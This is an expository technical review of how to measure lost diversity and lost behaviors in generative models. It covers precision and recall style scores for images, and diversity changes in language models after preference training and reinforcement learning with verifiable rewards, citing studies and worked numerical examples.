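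Naeem and colleagues had found that recall and coverage both declined gradually as they removed clusters from the generated data one at a time. The generated data started out identical to the real data, which consisted of ten clusters in 64 dimensions. The paper doesn't give the sample size for this test, but Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, repeated it with 1,000 points in each set throughout, and recall again responded to the removals. Keeping the number of points fixed corresponds to the bottom row of the table, and discarding scans corresponds to the middle row.

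Nishankar and colleagues discarded scans at random, although they describe their experiment as mode dropping. The 100 scans left at the end should contain roughly the same mix as the original 500, so what changed was mainly the sample size. The fall in coverage also mainly reflects the smaller sample. By the formula above, even a perfect model's coverage would drop from 0.97 to 0.60 if 400 of its 500 images were discarded. The experiment is good evidence that recall can move in the wrong direction when samples shrink, and a good reason never to compare scores from samples of different sizes, but it is not evidence about the loss of any particular kind of scan.

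Recall can still mislead when the sample size is fixed. Naeem and colleagues also thinned nine of the ten clusters together, gradually moving their generated points to the tenth. Recall barely changed until 90% of the generated points were in one cluster, and it dropped sharply only when the other nine were empty. Coverage declined throughout. Recall changed so little because the few points left in a shrinking cluster are far apart, so their balls are large and still contain most of the real points there. Once a cluster has k or fewer generated points, each point's k-th nearest neighbor is in another cluster, which makes the balls even larger.

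Gradual thinning is probably the more realistic case when a developer retrains a model, and recall responds least to this kind of change.

### Leaving out the outliers

*How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?*, the 2021 paper that objected to support-based recall, proposed a version that uses frequency. Take the smallest region that holds a share β of the model's output. Then R_β, the β-recall, is the share of real data inside that region. If the model matches the data exactly, R_β equals β for every β from 0 to 1, and the summary score measures how far the model departs from that line:

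integrated β-recall = 1 − 2 ∫ |R_β − β| dβ

The paper tested this on 10,000 handwritten digits from a conditional GAN, replacing more and more of the digits 1 to 9 with zeros. Standard recall did not change until the other digits were gone, while the integrated β-recall declined as more digits were replaced.

The design is less helpful for rare behaviors, because the smallest region holding most of the output leaves out the unusual part, which the paper treats as outliers. In its illustration, a distribution of cat pictures has orange tabbies and calicos as modes and caracals, an exotic cat, as outliers, so the score is of little use to someone who wants to track caracals. The score is also no more sensitive than ordinary recall. If a model loses a behavior with a 2% share and everything else grows in proportion, R_β becomes 0.98β and the integrated score drops from 1 to 0.98, the same two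 points that ordinary recall would lose.

### Testing the scores themselves

By 2025 there were at least six pairs of such scores, most of them introduced to fix a fault in an earlier one. Räisä and colleagues collected the known faults, turned each into a simple test with artificial data, and ran every score on every test. They concluded that all current scores of this type are flawed.

The tests have fixed pass marks. In the thinning test for the loss of modes, the real data again has ten clusters, and each set has 1,000 points. To pass, a diversity score must fall by at least 0.2 in total, and by at least 0.1 by the time 95% of the thinning is done. It must do this in 1, 8 and 64 dimensions.

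Three of the scores in their comparison are new here. Recall cover requires several generated points near a real one before it counts as covered, symmetric recall takes the lower of recall and coverage, and probabilistic recall replaces the yes-or-no decision for each real point with a probability. These are the results that bear most directly on lost behaviors:

| Test | Recall | Coverage | β-recall | Recall cover | Symmetric recall | Probabilistic recall |
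|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modes removed one at a time | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| Nine modes thinned together | fail | pass | fail | pass | fail | pass |
| Real modes added, then invented ones | pass | fail | fail | fail | fail | pass |
| One broad cluster spread over two real ones | fail | fail | fail | fail | fail | fail |
| A large difference in one dimension among many | fail | fail | fail | fail | fail | fail |
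| Passed, of 14 tests of basic purpose | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 7 |

Probabilistic recall does best, but it passes only half of the 14 tests. Räisä and colleagues recommend it among the diversity scores for anyone worried about dropped modes. The results for β-recall conflict with the digit experiment, where it worked. The data and sample sizes were different, so β-recall's response seems to depend a good deal on the setting.

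The failure on a single dimension is the most relevant to detecting the loss of a specific behavior. In that test, the real and generated data are identical in many dimensions and completely different in one. All the scores use straight-line distance, to which every dimension contributes, so the many matching dimensions outweigh the one that differs. The scores would have much the same problem with two opposed opinions on the same topic.

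Räisä and colleagues respond to the objection that artificial data is unrealistic by arguing that it isolates one fault at a time, and that a score that fails in a simple setting is unlikely to work in a complicated one. Another objection is that some of the tests may be faulty, and they reply that every score fails far more than one test. They also accept that an imperfect score can be useful if its users know where it fails.

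A difference of one or two passes is weak grounds for ranking the scores. When a newer score's developers reran the tests, seven of the old results flipped because the code used different random numbers in each session. Their own score failed one test with 0.947, where the pass mark was 0.95. These problems hardly affect the failures that all six scores share.

### Clipped Coverage and the missing trucks

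The newer score comes from Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2025), in *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage*. Ordinary coverage gives full credit for a real ball as soon as one generated point lands in it, however many real points the ball contains. Clipped Coverage gives partial credit:

raw score = (1/N) Σ_i min( number of generated points in the ball around x_i / k , 1 )

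The ball around a real point reaches to its k-th nearest real neighbor, so a well-matched model should put about k generated points in it. A ball with fewer gets a fractional score. Each ball's score is capped at 1 so that many generated images in one place can't make up for empty balls elsewhere.

Salvy and colleagues then calibrate the score by calculating what a perfect model would get if some proportion of its samples were useless, and rescaling so that 20% useless samples give 0.8, 40% give 0.6, and so on. The score can then be interpreted without comparing it with another model's. A GAN for chest X-rays scored 0.03, equivalent to a set in which only 3% of the images were good, which is too low for hospital use. Clipped Coverage passed 7 of the 14 tests of basic purpose by Räisä and colleagues. Salvy and colleagues argue that it should pass an eighth, because that test penalizes the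 score for falling when invented modes take samples away from the real ones.

They also checked whether Clipped Coverage responds to a rare mode that the model lacks entirely. They started with real and generated sets of 20,000 images each, from eight of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. When they added trucks to the real set only, a few at a time, the score fell.

They write that the score is sensitive even when the trucks make up only 0.00125% of the real set. That figure can't be right, because one truck in a set of 20,000 images is already 0.005%. Elsewhere they give the upper ends of the two ranges they tried as 0.0125% (two or three trucks) and 0.125% (25 trucks), so the 0.00125% probably has a misplaced decimal point.

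Even with the share corrected, the result has limited practical value. The test was designed to vary only the number of trucks, so even a tiny drop could show up. The absence of 25 trucks can lower the score by at most a few thousandths. When Salvy and colleagues repeated another test on different ImageNet samples, the score's standard deviation reached 0.008, even with 50,000 images in each set. A developer comparing two real models could not tell the effect of the missing trucks from random sampling variation.

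The score can also rise when a developer narrows a model's range. Truncation, which hurt BigGAN-deep, restricts a model to typical outputs. When Salvy and colleagues applied it moderately to StyleGAN's bedroom images, Clipped Coverage rose because real images in dense regions went from barely covered to fully covered. The score fell only with stronger truncation, when many real images lost all coverage.

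### Separating thin supply from surplus

*CADMA* (2026) handles the problem of shared credit differently. Like coverage, it uses balls around the real points, but it limits their size and lets each generated image count toward only one real image. Suppose the same generated ostrich falls inside the balls around three real ostrich photographs. Ordinary coverage counts all three as covered. CADMA pairs the generated ostrich with one of them and leaves the other two unmatched.

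An algorithm finds the largest possible number of such pairs. With equal numbers of real and generated images, this divides the outcome into several parts, each expressed as a share of N:

- **Capacity-aware coverage** is the number of pairs.
- **The dropping score** is the number of real images that have a generated image in their ball but no partner left for them. The model produces this kind of thing, but not enough of it.
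- **The collapse score** is the number of generated images that lie near real ones but find no partner. The model produces too many of them.

Real images with nothing in their balls count toward neither the dropping score nor the collapse score. They are what remains after subtracting the pairs and the dropping score from the total. The name "dropping score" is therefore misleading, because a behavior that has vanished completely adds nothing to it. In a test with seven clusters, the dropping score rose as six of the clusters thinned out, then fell when those six became empty.

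The division is still informative. The table shows results for four ImageNet generators, each with 25,000 real and 25,000 generated images. The uncovered share is calculated from the two columns before it.

| Generator | Capacity-aware coverage | Dropping score | Uncovered real images | Collapse score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADM (diffusion) | 0.492 | 0.308 | 20.0% | 0.027 |
| BigGAN (GAN) | 0.461 | 0.180 | 35.9% | 0.113 |
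| DiT-XL-2 (diffusion) | 0.786 | 0.087 | 12.7% | 0.042 |
| DiT-XL-2, strong guidance | 0.826 | 0.035 | 13.9% | 0.145 |

ADM and BigGAN have similar main scores but different problems, so a developer would fix them differently. ADM mostly generates too few of some kinds of images it can produce. More than a third of the real photographs have no BigGAN image near them, and BigGAN's images are repetitive elsewhere.

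### The best case for a better total

These scores became much more accurate between 2019 and 2026. *CADMA* reports four tests, using artificial clusters and CIFAR-10 images, in which the right answer was known. The average error was 0.213 for nearest-neighbor recall, 0.209 for coverage, 0.035 for Clipped Coverage and 0.027 for capacity-aware coverage. A score with an error of 0.2 is nearly useless for judging how much a model has lost, while an error of 0.03 is small enough for the score to be helpful.

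These scores can also reveal losses that people overlook. The generated brain scans in the *M3-Score* study are difficult to tell from real ones by eye, yet they covered only 38% of the real scans, while scans from other patients covered 97%. Nobody had to list the kinds of scan that might be missing, whereas a test for a named behavior can find only the losses that someone thought to look for. The scores are also quick to compute. For 50,000 images on each side, the CADMA calculation takes a little over three minutes once the embeddings exist, and the matching step adds about 1%.

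Some of these methods can also help identify the missing content. They classify each real image as covered or not, so a developer can collect the uncovered ones and look at them. *CADMA* does this for StyleGAN-XL on CIFAR-10 and finds old-style aircraft and roosters among the pictures the model fails to produce, ostrich-like birds among those it produces too rarely, and red cars among those it produces too often. Inspecting images this way is a good first step for a team that doesn't know what its model has lost.

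The list of uncovered images is the same for every pairing, but the list of under-supplied ones can vary. Several pairings can have the same maximum size, so which of the three ostrich photographs ends up without a partner may depend on the software.

### What a total still leaves open

A developer who reads only the score can tell from a fall that something is missing, but not what. The score may not fall at all when a behavior is lost. In the ten-point example, if the generated point at 3.2 is replaced with one at 8.2, the model loses the behavior around 3 and gains the one around 8. Coverage stays at 0.8, and recall rises from 0.8 to 1.0 because the new point sits in the old gap and the balls now join up.

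The two DiT-XL-2 rows show something similar in a real model. Guidance makes a diffusion model follow the requested class more closely, but usually reduces variety. Strong guidance raised capacity-aware coverage from 0.786 to 0.826, but the uncovered share also rose, from 12.7% to 13.9%, which means about 300 more real photographs had nothing generated near them. The score rose because better supply in regions the model already reached outweighed this loss. This doesn't always happen. When *CADMA* tested smooth sampling on another generator, VAR, the main score rose and the uncovered share fell slightly at all four model sizes.

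The uncovered share is also a total. Each ImageNet class has 25 photographs in this comparison, so if all 25 balloon photographs became uncovered and 25 photographs from other classes became covered, the share would stay the same.

All of this assumes that the embedding separates the behavior from its neighbors. When Naeem and colleagues computed coverage for a model that generates spoken digits, the same recordings scored 0.020 with a network trained on photographs and 0.653 with an untrained one. In the brain-scan study, Nishankar and colleagues used distance from the average real scan to tell real scans from generated ones. This distance ranked a real and a generated scan correctly 82% of the time with a network trained on medical images, but 56% of the time with the Inception network used to compute the FID, which is little better than guessing.

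## Diversity after preference training

A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous collection of text. The resulting *base model* can continue almost any text, but it often fails to follow instructions or drifts off topic. Developers correct this with *preference training*, which uses people's or another model's judgments about which answer is better. Several research groups have found that a model's answers become more alike afterward. They disagree about how much of the lost variety was valuable, and few checked which answers had disappeared.

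### Rewards and the penalty

The best-known form of preference training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It usually has three stages:

1. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the base model learns from examples of good answers.
2. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices and gives any answer a numerical score.
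3. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring answers more likely.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular alternative, has the same goal but trains the language model on the preference pairs without a separate reward model.

The third stage would destroy variety if developers ran it without a safeguard. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, showed that a model that maximizes its average reward, and nothing else, puts all its probability on the answer with the highest score. Any other answer lowers the average. This holds even if the reward model captures human preferences perfectly. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which is usually the one that came out of the supervised stage:

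objective = average reward − β · KL( π ‖ π₀ )

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is the starting model, KL is the same divergence as in the Inception Score, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible model under this objective gives each answer y the probability

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) / Z

where r(y) is the reward for the answer and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

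The penalty prevents a total collapse, but it protects rare answers poorly. In the A-to-E example, the old model gives the minority opinion D 2% of the time. If β is 0.05 and the reward model scores D 0.1 lower than the other answers, D's share falls to 0.28%. With a gap of 0.3, it falls to 0.005%, or one answer in 20,000. The formula never reduces a share to zero, so recall in its strict sense would not change.

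Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) point out in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* that such a gap can come from a slight majority among the people who compared the answers. The gap therefore doesn't necessarily mean that D is a bad answer.

A gap can also arise because D is unusual. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people tend to prefer familiar text, which they call typicality bias. They took 6,874 pairs of answers that human raters had judged equally correct and compared the raters' helpfulness scores with the probability a base model gave each answer. The more probable answer tended to get the higher score. If the reward contains a term α · ln π₀(y) for typicality, and the answers are otherwise equally good, the best model becomes

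π*(y) ∝ π₀(y)^γ, with γ = 1 + α/β

Any γ above 1 shifts probability from rare answers to common ones. At γ = 2, the old model's shares of 93%, 5% and 2% become 99.67%, 0.29% and 0.05%, although nobody considers A better than D. The bias is well supported, but its size is less certain. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and the clearer one may be more probable and more helpful.

Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, proposes a cause for the loss of diversity that lies in the network itself. A language model turns the text so far into a list of features, from which its last layer computes the probability of each possible next token. In the two models Tomihari examined, these lists pointed in similar directions even for unrelated texts, with average cosine similarities of 0.61 and 0.66 (1 would mean the same direction). Rewarding a token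 in one text therefore tends to make it more likely in others too. The rewarded token usually had a high probability already, since the model generated it.

### Many answers to one prompt, or one answer to many

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) measured how each training stage changes a model. They used LLaMA models with 7 billion parameters on two tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and following general instructions. For summarization, they had about 120,000 example summaries and 64,000 human comparisons. For instruction following, they used models that another group had released. The penalty strength was 0.05, as in the example above.

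For the diversity test they took 500 posts and drew 16 summaries of each from every model. They scored the summaries in three ways:

- **Wording:** how many of the sequences of one to five words are distinct, with a correction for length.
- **Meaning:** one minus the average similarity of the embeddings.
- **Logic:** how often sentences from different summaries contradict each other rather than imply each other, as judged by another network.

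They applied each measure D both within and across prompts. With O_i for the set of summaries of post i,

per-prompt diversity = (1/N) Σ_i D(O_i)

across-prompt diversity = D( the first summary from every O_i )

Summaries of a single post were much less diverse in wording and meaning after RLHF than after SFT, but not in logic. Across posts, the gap between RLHF and SFT in diversity of wording and meaning was much smaller. Another model, OPT, showed the same trends at five sizes.

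Per-prompt diversity can fall while across-prompt diversity stays the same, because across-prompt diversity also depends on how much the prompt determines the answer. Suppose a model answers each of two questions "yes" half the time and "no" half the time. After training, it always answers "yes" to the first and "no" to the second. The per-prompt entropy has fallen from 0.69 to zero, and a user can no longer get a "no" to the first question or a "yes" to the second. The across-prompt entropy is still 0.69, because "yes" and "no" are still equally common across the two questions.

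The small drop in across-prompt diversity that Kirk and colleagues found suggests that the RLHF model wrote in a more uniform style whatever the post was about. They also used the reward model without further training, drawing 16 summaries of each post from the supervised model and keeping the one with the highest score. The summaries chosen this way were at least as diverse across prompts, in both wording and meaning, as the supervised model's. The reward model's scores alone therefore don't explain the drop.

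When Kirk and colleagues raised the penalty, per-prompt diversity and performance both fell, even though a higher penalty should keep the model closer to its starting point and preserve more variety. The formula for π* describes the ideal end point of training, which a real run may not reach. On instruction following, they found no meaningful difference in diversity. They suspect this is because their measures suit texts of about a sentence and are distorted by the longer answers of RLHF models. The evidence for a large drop therefore comes from summarization, where most users want only one good answer.

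### Counting only the outputs that work

Random text would score very well on most diversity measures. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, therefore proposed *effective semantic diversity*, which gives credit only for usable outputs. For K outputs to the same prompt, it is

effective semantic diversity = (number of distinct valid outputs) / K

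The study used 108 open-ended programming tasks, made by removing the goal from competition problems. Each prompt gives only the input format, an example and the function name, and the model may write any program that fits. A program is valid if it runs without error and returns something on every test input. Two programs count as the same if their results agree on all test inputs, even if their code differs. Each model wrote 32 programs per task.

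They also used 100 creative writing prompts. No test can check a story, so another language model rated the quality of each story and the similarity of each pair. Each pair's score was the product of its two quality ratings, multiplied by one minus the similarity.

The table compares supervised and preference-trained models from the same Llama families. The numbers are effect sizes (Cohen's d), which is the difference between the averages in units of standard deviation. Positive numbers mean the preference-trained models scored higher.

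| Measure | Programs | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Validity or quality | +0.97 | +2.36 |
| Effective semantic diversity | +0.77 | +1.54 |
| Diversity regardless of quality | −1.86 | −2.39 |
| Diversity among valid programs only | −1.31 | – |

Preference-trained models produced more distinct, usable outputs because more of their programs were valid, even though those valid programs duplicated one another more often. Reinforcement learning strongly increased effective semantic diversity for programs, but the smaller gain from DPO could have been due to chance.

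This is a good reason not to treat every drop in a raw diversity score as a loss. But effective semantic diversity is also a total, and it follows from the formula that it can rise while one valid kind of program disappears. Shypula and colleagues did not test for this. One of their tasks gives the model nothing but sets of four real numbers, and the example values look like pairs of latitudes and longitudes. Suppose 32 hypothetical attempts come out as follows, and a developer particularly wants programs that compute distances:

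| What the program returns | Supervised model | Preference-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 5 | 12 |
| Average | 3 | 7 |
| Largest number | 2 | 4 |
| Distance on the globe (target) | 2 | 0 |
| Smallest number | 0 | 3 |
| Sorted list | 0 | 2 |
| Nothing valid | 20 | 4 |
| **Effective semantic diversity** | **4/32 = 0.125** | **5/32 = 0.156** |
| **Share of valid pairs that differ** | **0.77** | **0.74** |

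The hypothetical numbers follow the pattern in the study. Many more programs are valid, the valid ones are slightly more alike, and the total rises. But the only kind of program that seems to interpret the input correctly no longer appears.

### An entropy that can't fall

In image models, preference training can remove most of the visible variety while one popular diversity measure stays the same. In *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails*, Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained flow-matching models, which, like the closely related diffusion models, turn noise into an image in many small steps. The training algorithm generates several images for each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The images improved, but portraits came to share the same face, pose and background, and living rooms came to share the same layout.

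Reinforcement learning researchers often watch for such a collapse with *policy entropy*, which measures how random each single step is. (In a language model, a step is the choice of the next token.) In the image models, each step works like this:

next image = μ(current image) + σ · noise

The network computes only the center μ. The developer fixes σ, the strength of the noise, in advance. The entropy of such a step depends on σ and on the number of dimensions d, but not on μ:

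H = (d/2) · (1 + ln(2πσ²))

Training changes μ but not σ, so the policy entropy is constant whatever the model learns. The measured entropy stayed almost flat during training, but the variance of the images fell.

For example, in one dimension, suppose the last step adds noise with σ = 1, centered at −10 in half of all runs and at 10 in the other half. If training moves the center to 10 in every run, one of the two kinds of image disappears, but the entropy of the step stays at 1.42.

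The fixed entropy also makes a common remedy ineffective. Developers often add an entropy bonus to the reward to prevent collapse, but here the bonus would be the same for every version of the model. Tan and colleagues attribute the collapse to the training algorithm, which concentrates probability where rewards are high and gets no feedback about kinds of image that the current model no longer generates. They instead use *perceptual entropy*, which measures how widely a vision network's features vary across the generated images. Adding this measure to training improved the balance between quality and variety in two image models.

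### Was the lost variety worth keeping?

*From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2024) gives the most reassuring account. It compares the base version of Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) with its preference-trained chat version on questions that have several reasonable answers. On 434 contested questions, such as whether dinosaurs were on Noah's ark, the chat model's answers to the same question shared about twice as many words with each other as the base model's did. The chat model's answers were also about eleven times as long and were rated more helpful, at 4.78 out of 5 against 2.21.

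Lake and colleagues then checked whether the chat model had lost useful content. For each of 50 open-ended questions, they sampled five answers from the base model and had GPT-4 judge how helpful each one was and how much of it a chat answer covered. The base answers with content that the chat model left out were mostly unhelpful, and much of the helpful content reappeared in the chat model's single long answer. In their terms, the model had moved from *distributional pluralism*, where different answers give different views, to *Overton pluralism*, where one answer presents the range of reasonable views.

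This works for information and arguments, which can be combined in one answer. It can't work for jokes, stories or programs, since one story with ten endings doesn't replace ten different stories. The test is also weak for rare content, because an answer that the base model gives 2% of the time would be missing from about 90% of sets of five answers.

Another defense is that the variety is still in the model and a better prompt can recover it. Zhang and colleagues ask the model for five answers with their probabilities instead of one answer, a technique they call verbalized sampling. They tried it on poems with Tülu 3, a 70-billion-parameter model whose developers released the version from each training stage. The base model's diversity score was 45.4%. After DPO, the model kept 23.8% of that diversity with ordinary prompting (a score of 10.8%) and 66.8% with verbalized sampling.

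They also asked models to name a US state, and the models mostly replied with California or Texas. When they asked Claude 4 Sonnet to list states with probabilities, the probabilities were close to how often each state appears in a large collection of training text, so the model still had the other states available.

The improvement may not come from the probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalized sampling with a plain request for all possible answers to simple questions. With up to 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the possibilities with the plain request and 77.6% with the original verbalized sampling prompt. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 92.4% and 89.3%. If anything, this strengthens the case for hidden variety, because an ordinary request brings it out. But the user has to know to ask for it, and a third of the poem diversity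 didn't come back.

The Tülu figures also show that preference training is not the only cause of the loss of diversity. With ordinary prompting, diversity had already dropped from 45.4% to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning, about 70% of the total fall. The chat format may cause part of this drop. *The Price of Format* (Yun, An and colleagues) found that the fixed markers chat models use to separate the user's words from the model's make the output more uniform, even at settings that increase randomness. Supervised training does not always reduce diversity, however. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that answers could also be more diverse than the target, depending on the model and the data, and that fine-tuning could correct the error in either direction.

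Some of the evidence that the narrowing is real comes from comparing models. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,000 open-ended requests from real users and found that models repeat themselves and, more strikingly, resemble one another. When they asked 25 models for 50 metaphors each about time, The Decoder reported, nearly all the answers fell into two groups, one describing time as a river and the other as a weaver. Turning up the randomness didn't help much. According to KQED, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept naming the toad in a short story Ziggy or Pip.

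If every model gives the same few answers, a user can't recover the rest by switching models. But the comparison covers only finished models, so it can't show how much of the sameness comes from preference training and how much from similar training text. Jiang and colleagues found that reward models matched human ratings less well on answers about which people's tastes differed, even when the answers were of similar overall quality. This is one sign that points to preference training, because it matters most in these cases that a reward model doesn't favor a single answer.

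### Named positions before and after training

Most studies of diversity after preference training report only totals, including those by Kirk and colleagues and by Shypula and colleagues. At least two studies, by Lake and colleagues and by Dierking and colleagues, follow named positions, but neither follows a rare one.

Lake and colleagues sorted five answers to each of the 434 contested questions into "yes", "no", "both" and "other" (answers that missed the question). Most of the base model's answers were a plain "yes" or "no". After preference training, "both" became much more common, and the five answers to a question agreed with each other more often. Entropy alone would have shown only a loss of variety, while the categories show that two-sided answers replaced one-sided ones. But the categories are too broad to show which views a "both" answer includes. It may present the two main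 views and leave out a third, and a reader who wants the best case for an unpopular view may not find it.

Dierking and colleagues set out to cause a loss and watch it happen. They used questions about everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, one for each end of a cultural value such as individualism against collectivism. There were six such values. For each end of each value, they trained a separate copy of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to prefer that end, and tested the copies at intervals on questions they had held back. All three models had supervised training, and some copies had DPO or RLHF instead. At each point they measured three things:

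- **Default:** which answer the model chooses when the question doesn't mention a value.
- **Steering:** whether it can choose either answer when told which value to follow.
- **Recognition:** whether it can tell which answer expresses which value.

As intended, supervised training moved the models' default almost entirely to the trained side early in the first pass through the data, including on topics left out of the training. But it also made the models harder to steer. They were highly steerable in both directions at first, but as training went on they increasingly chose the trained side even when told to follow the other. DPO and RLHF had the same effects, and a weaker penalty made steering worse.

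When the models could not be steered to give the other answer, they usually failed to identify it too, so the problem was more a lack of recognition than a refusal. This is evidence against the view that a better prompt can always recover answers that training has suppressed.

The loss was partial. Steering declined later when the models wrote freely than when they chose between two options, and some versions that no longer picked the untrained side could still argue for it. Some of the early failure may therefore be a learned response to the multiple-choice format. A little more training on recognition questions alone also restored much of the steering and left the default mostly unchanged.

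Deliberately one-sided training is very different from how companies train their products, which involves combining many goals, and Dierking and colleagues don't claim otherwise. Their experiment shows what pressure toward one view can do, but not how often this happens in practice. A copy's default entropy would be near zero whichever of the two views it had lost.

They also tested a way to prevent the loss. The developer sets a target share for each position, another language model identifies the position each answer takes, and training raises the reward while keeping the shares near their targets. In their experiments, this improved the reward on one value and brought the mix of default answers on another closer to its target. The method can protect only positions the developer listed beforehand.

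## Reasoning training that raises accuracy and loses solvable questions

In 2025, several research groups found that training a language model to reason could raise its average accuracy but leave it unable to solve some problems it had solved before. This evidence is easier to interpret than the evidence on opinions or stories because a program can check each answer. Some researchers checked each test question and counted those a model could no longer solve.

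### Rewards from a checking program

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) works much like RLHF, but a program replaces the reward model. For mathematics and programming problems, the program gives a reward of 1 if the final result is correct or the code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 were early models trained this way.

GRPO, the most common training algorithm in these studies, compares several answers to the same question. With r_i for the reward of answer i, it computes an *advantage*:

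A_i = (r_i − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If two of eight answers are correct, each correct one has an advantage of 1.73 and becomes more likely, while each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58 and becomes less likely. If all eight are wrong, their rewards are identical, so the question has no effect on the update.

### One attempt or many

The usual measure of accuracy is the chance that a single answer is correct. To find out what a model can solve at all, researchers give it many attempts. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k answers is correct. For a question that the model solves with probability p,

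pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

In practice, researchers generate n answers, with n at least as large as k, and count the c correct ones. The estimate is then

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k answers picked from the n are all wrong.

Pass@1 can rise while pass@k falls. Suppose a test has two questions. Before training, the model solves the first 50% of the time and the second 2% of the time. After training, it solves the first question 90% of the time and never solves the second. Pass@1 rises from 26% to 45%, but pass@256 falls from almost 100% to 50%.

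### Base models overtake trained ones

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts, k, rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of undergraduate-level science and mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at k = 128.

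They also followed a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B, through GRPO training on 2,000 competition problems. These are its results on 821 problems held back for testing:

| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The first 150 training steps raised accuracy by 14.9 points and lowered pass@256 by 0.8 points. The next 300 steps raised accuracy by only 3.2 points and lowered pass@256 by 4.4 points.

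However, RLVR doesn't always reduce pass@256. When Yue and colleagues compared six training algorithms on the same 821 problems, three of them (PPO, RLOO and Reinforce++) matched or slightly exceeded the base model at k = 256. On an easier test, MATH500, all six exceeded it. The differences are only a few problems, so they are weak evidence of a gain.

For two tests, Yue and colleagues list which problems each model solved. The base model solved 23 of the 30 problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a stretch of about 50 programming problems, a trained model failed to solve four that its starting model had solved and solved one that the starting model had not.

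Less random output only partly explains why the trained model solves fewer problems than the base model at large k. When Yue and colleagues made a trained model's output more random, until its entropy matched the base model's, it still solved fewer. Adding a penalty for moving away from the starting model left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower. Kirk and colleagues similarly found that diversity fell unexpectedly when they raised the penalty in RLHF.

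### Kept, gained and lost questions

Pass@k is still a total, so newly solved questions can offset lost ones. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, therefore matched the results question by question. They gave the starting model and the trained model the same number of attempts at each question, up to 8,192 in mathematics and usually 1,024 or 2,048 elsewhere. They then sorted the questions into four groups:

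- **Kept:** both models solved the question at least once.
- **Gained:** only the trained model solved it.
- **Lost:** only the starting model solved it.
- **Never solved:** neither model solved it.

From these counts they calculated three rates:

retention = kept / (kept + lost)

discovery = gained / (kept + gained)

net change = (gained − lost) / (kept + gained + lost)

| Trained model | Kept | Gained | Lost | Never solved | Retention |
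|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 | 94% |
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 | 93% |
| AceReason-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 | 98% |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 | 97% |
| AceReason-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 | 99% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus (14B) | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 | 99% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 | 88% |
| OVR-7B (images and text) | 781 | 3 | 4 | 516 | 99% |

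Every model lost more questions than it gained. NVIDIA trained its ProRL model for an unusually long time to help it find new solutions. The second version lost 175 questions and gained 48, for a discovery rate of 2% and a net change of −5%.

Ordinary accuracy tests did not show the losses. In leg counting, one of Wu and colleagues' tasks, a model adds up the legs in a list of animals. With one attempt per question, ProRL solved 28% of the questions and the starting model solved 4%. With 1,024 attempts, ProRL solved 30% and the starting model solved 40%. ProRL needed at most two attempts for almost every question it could solve.

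Coverage can also stay the same while the set of solved questions changes. AceReason-7B and its starting model each solved 12 of the 50 questions in a test of correcting typing errors (24.0% coverage), but only 10 of those questions were the same. In the terms of the ecological surveys, the net change is zero, but the exchange ratio is 4/14, or 0.29, because two questions were lost and two gained among the 14 that either model solved.

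Wu and colleagues checked whether these losses showed up in the models' probabilities. They measured the *perplexity* of reference solutions by two stronger models, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4, under each tested model. Perplexity is one divided by the typical probability (the geometric mean) that a model gives each token of a text, so 1 means perfect prediction. For the lost AIME 2024 questions, the perplexity of Claude's solutions rose from 1.70 under the starting model to 2.12 under ProRL, which means the typical probability per token fell from 59% to 47%.

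Perplexity rose in every comparison on lost questions and fell on gained ones, which suggests that the changes were not just sampling noise. But it also rose on questions that neither model solved, from 8.76 to 14.91 for Claude's solutions to AIME 2024. Part of the rise may therefore have occurred only because ProRL's style had moved away from that of the reference solutions.

### Supervised training from the same starting point

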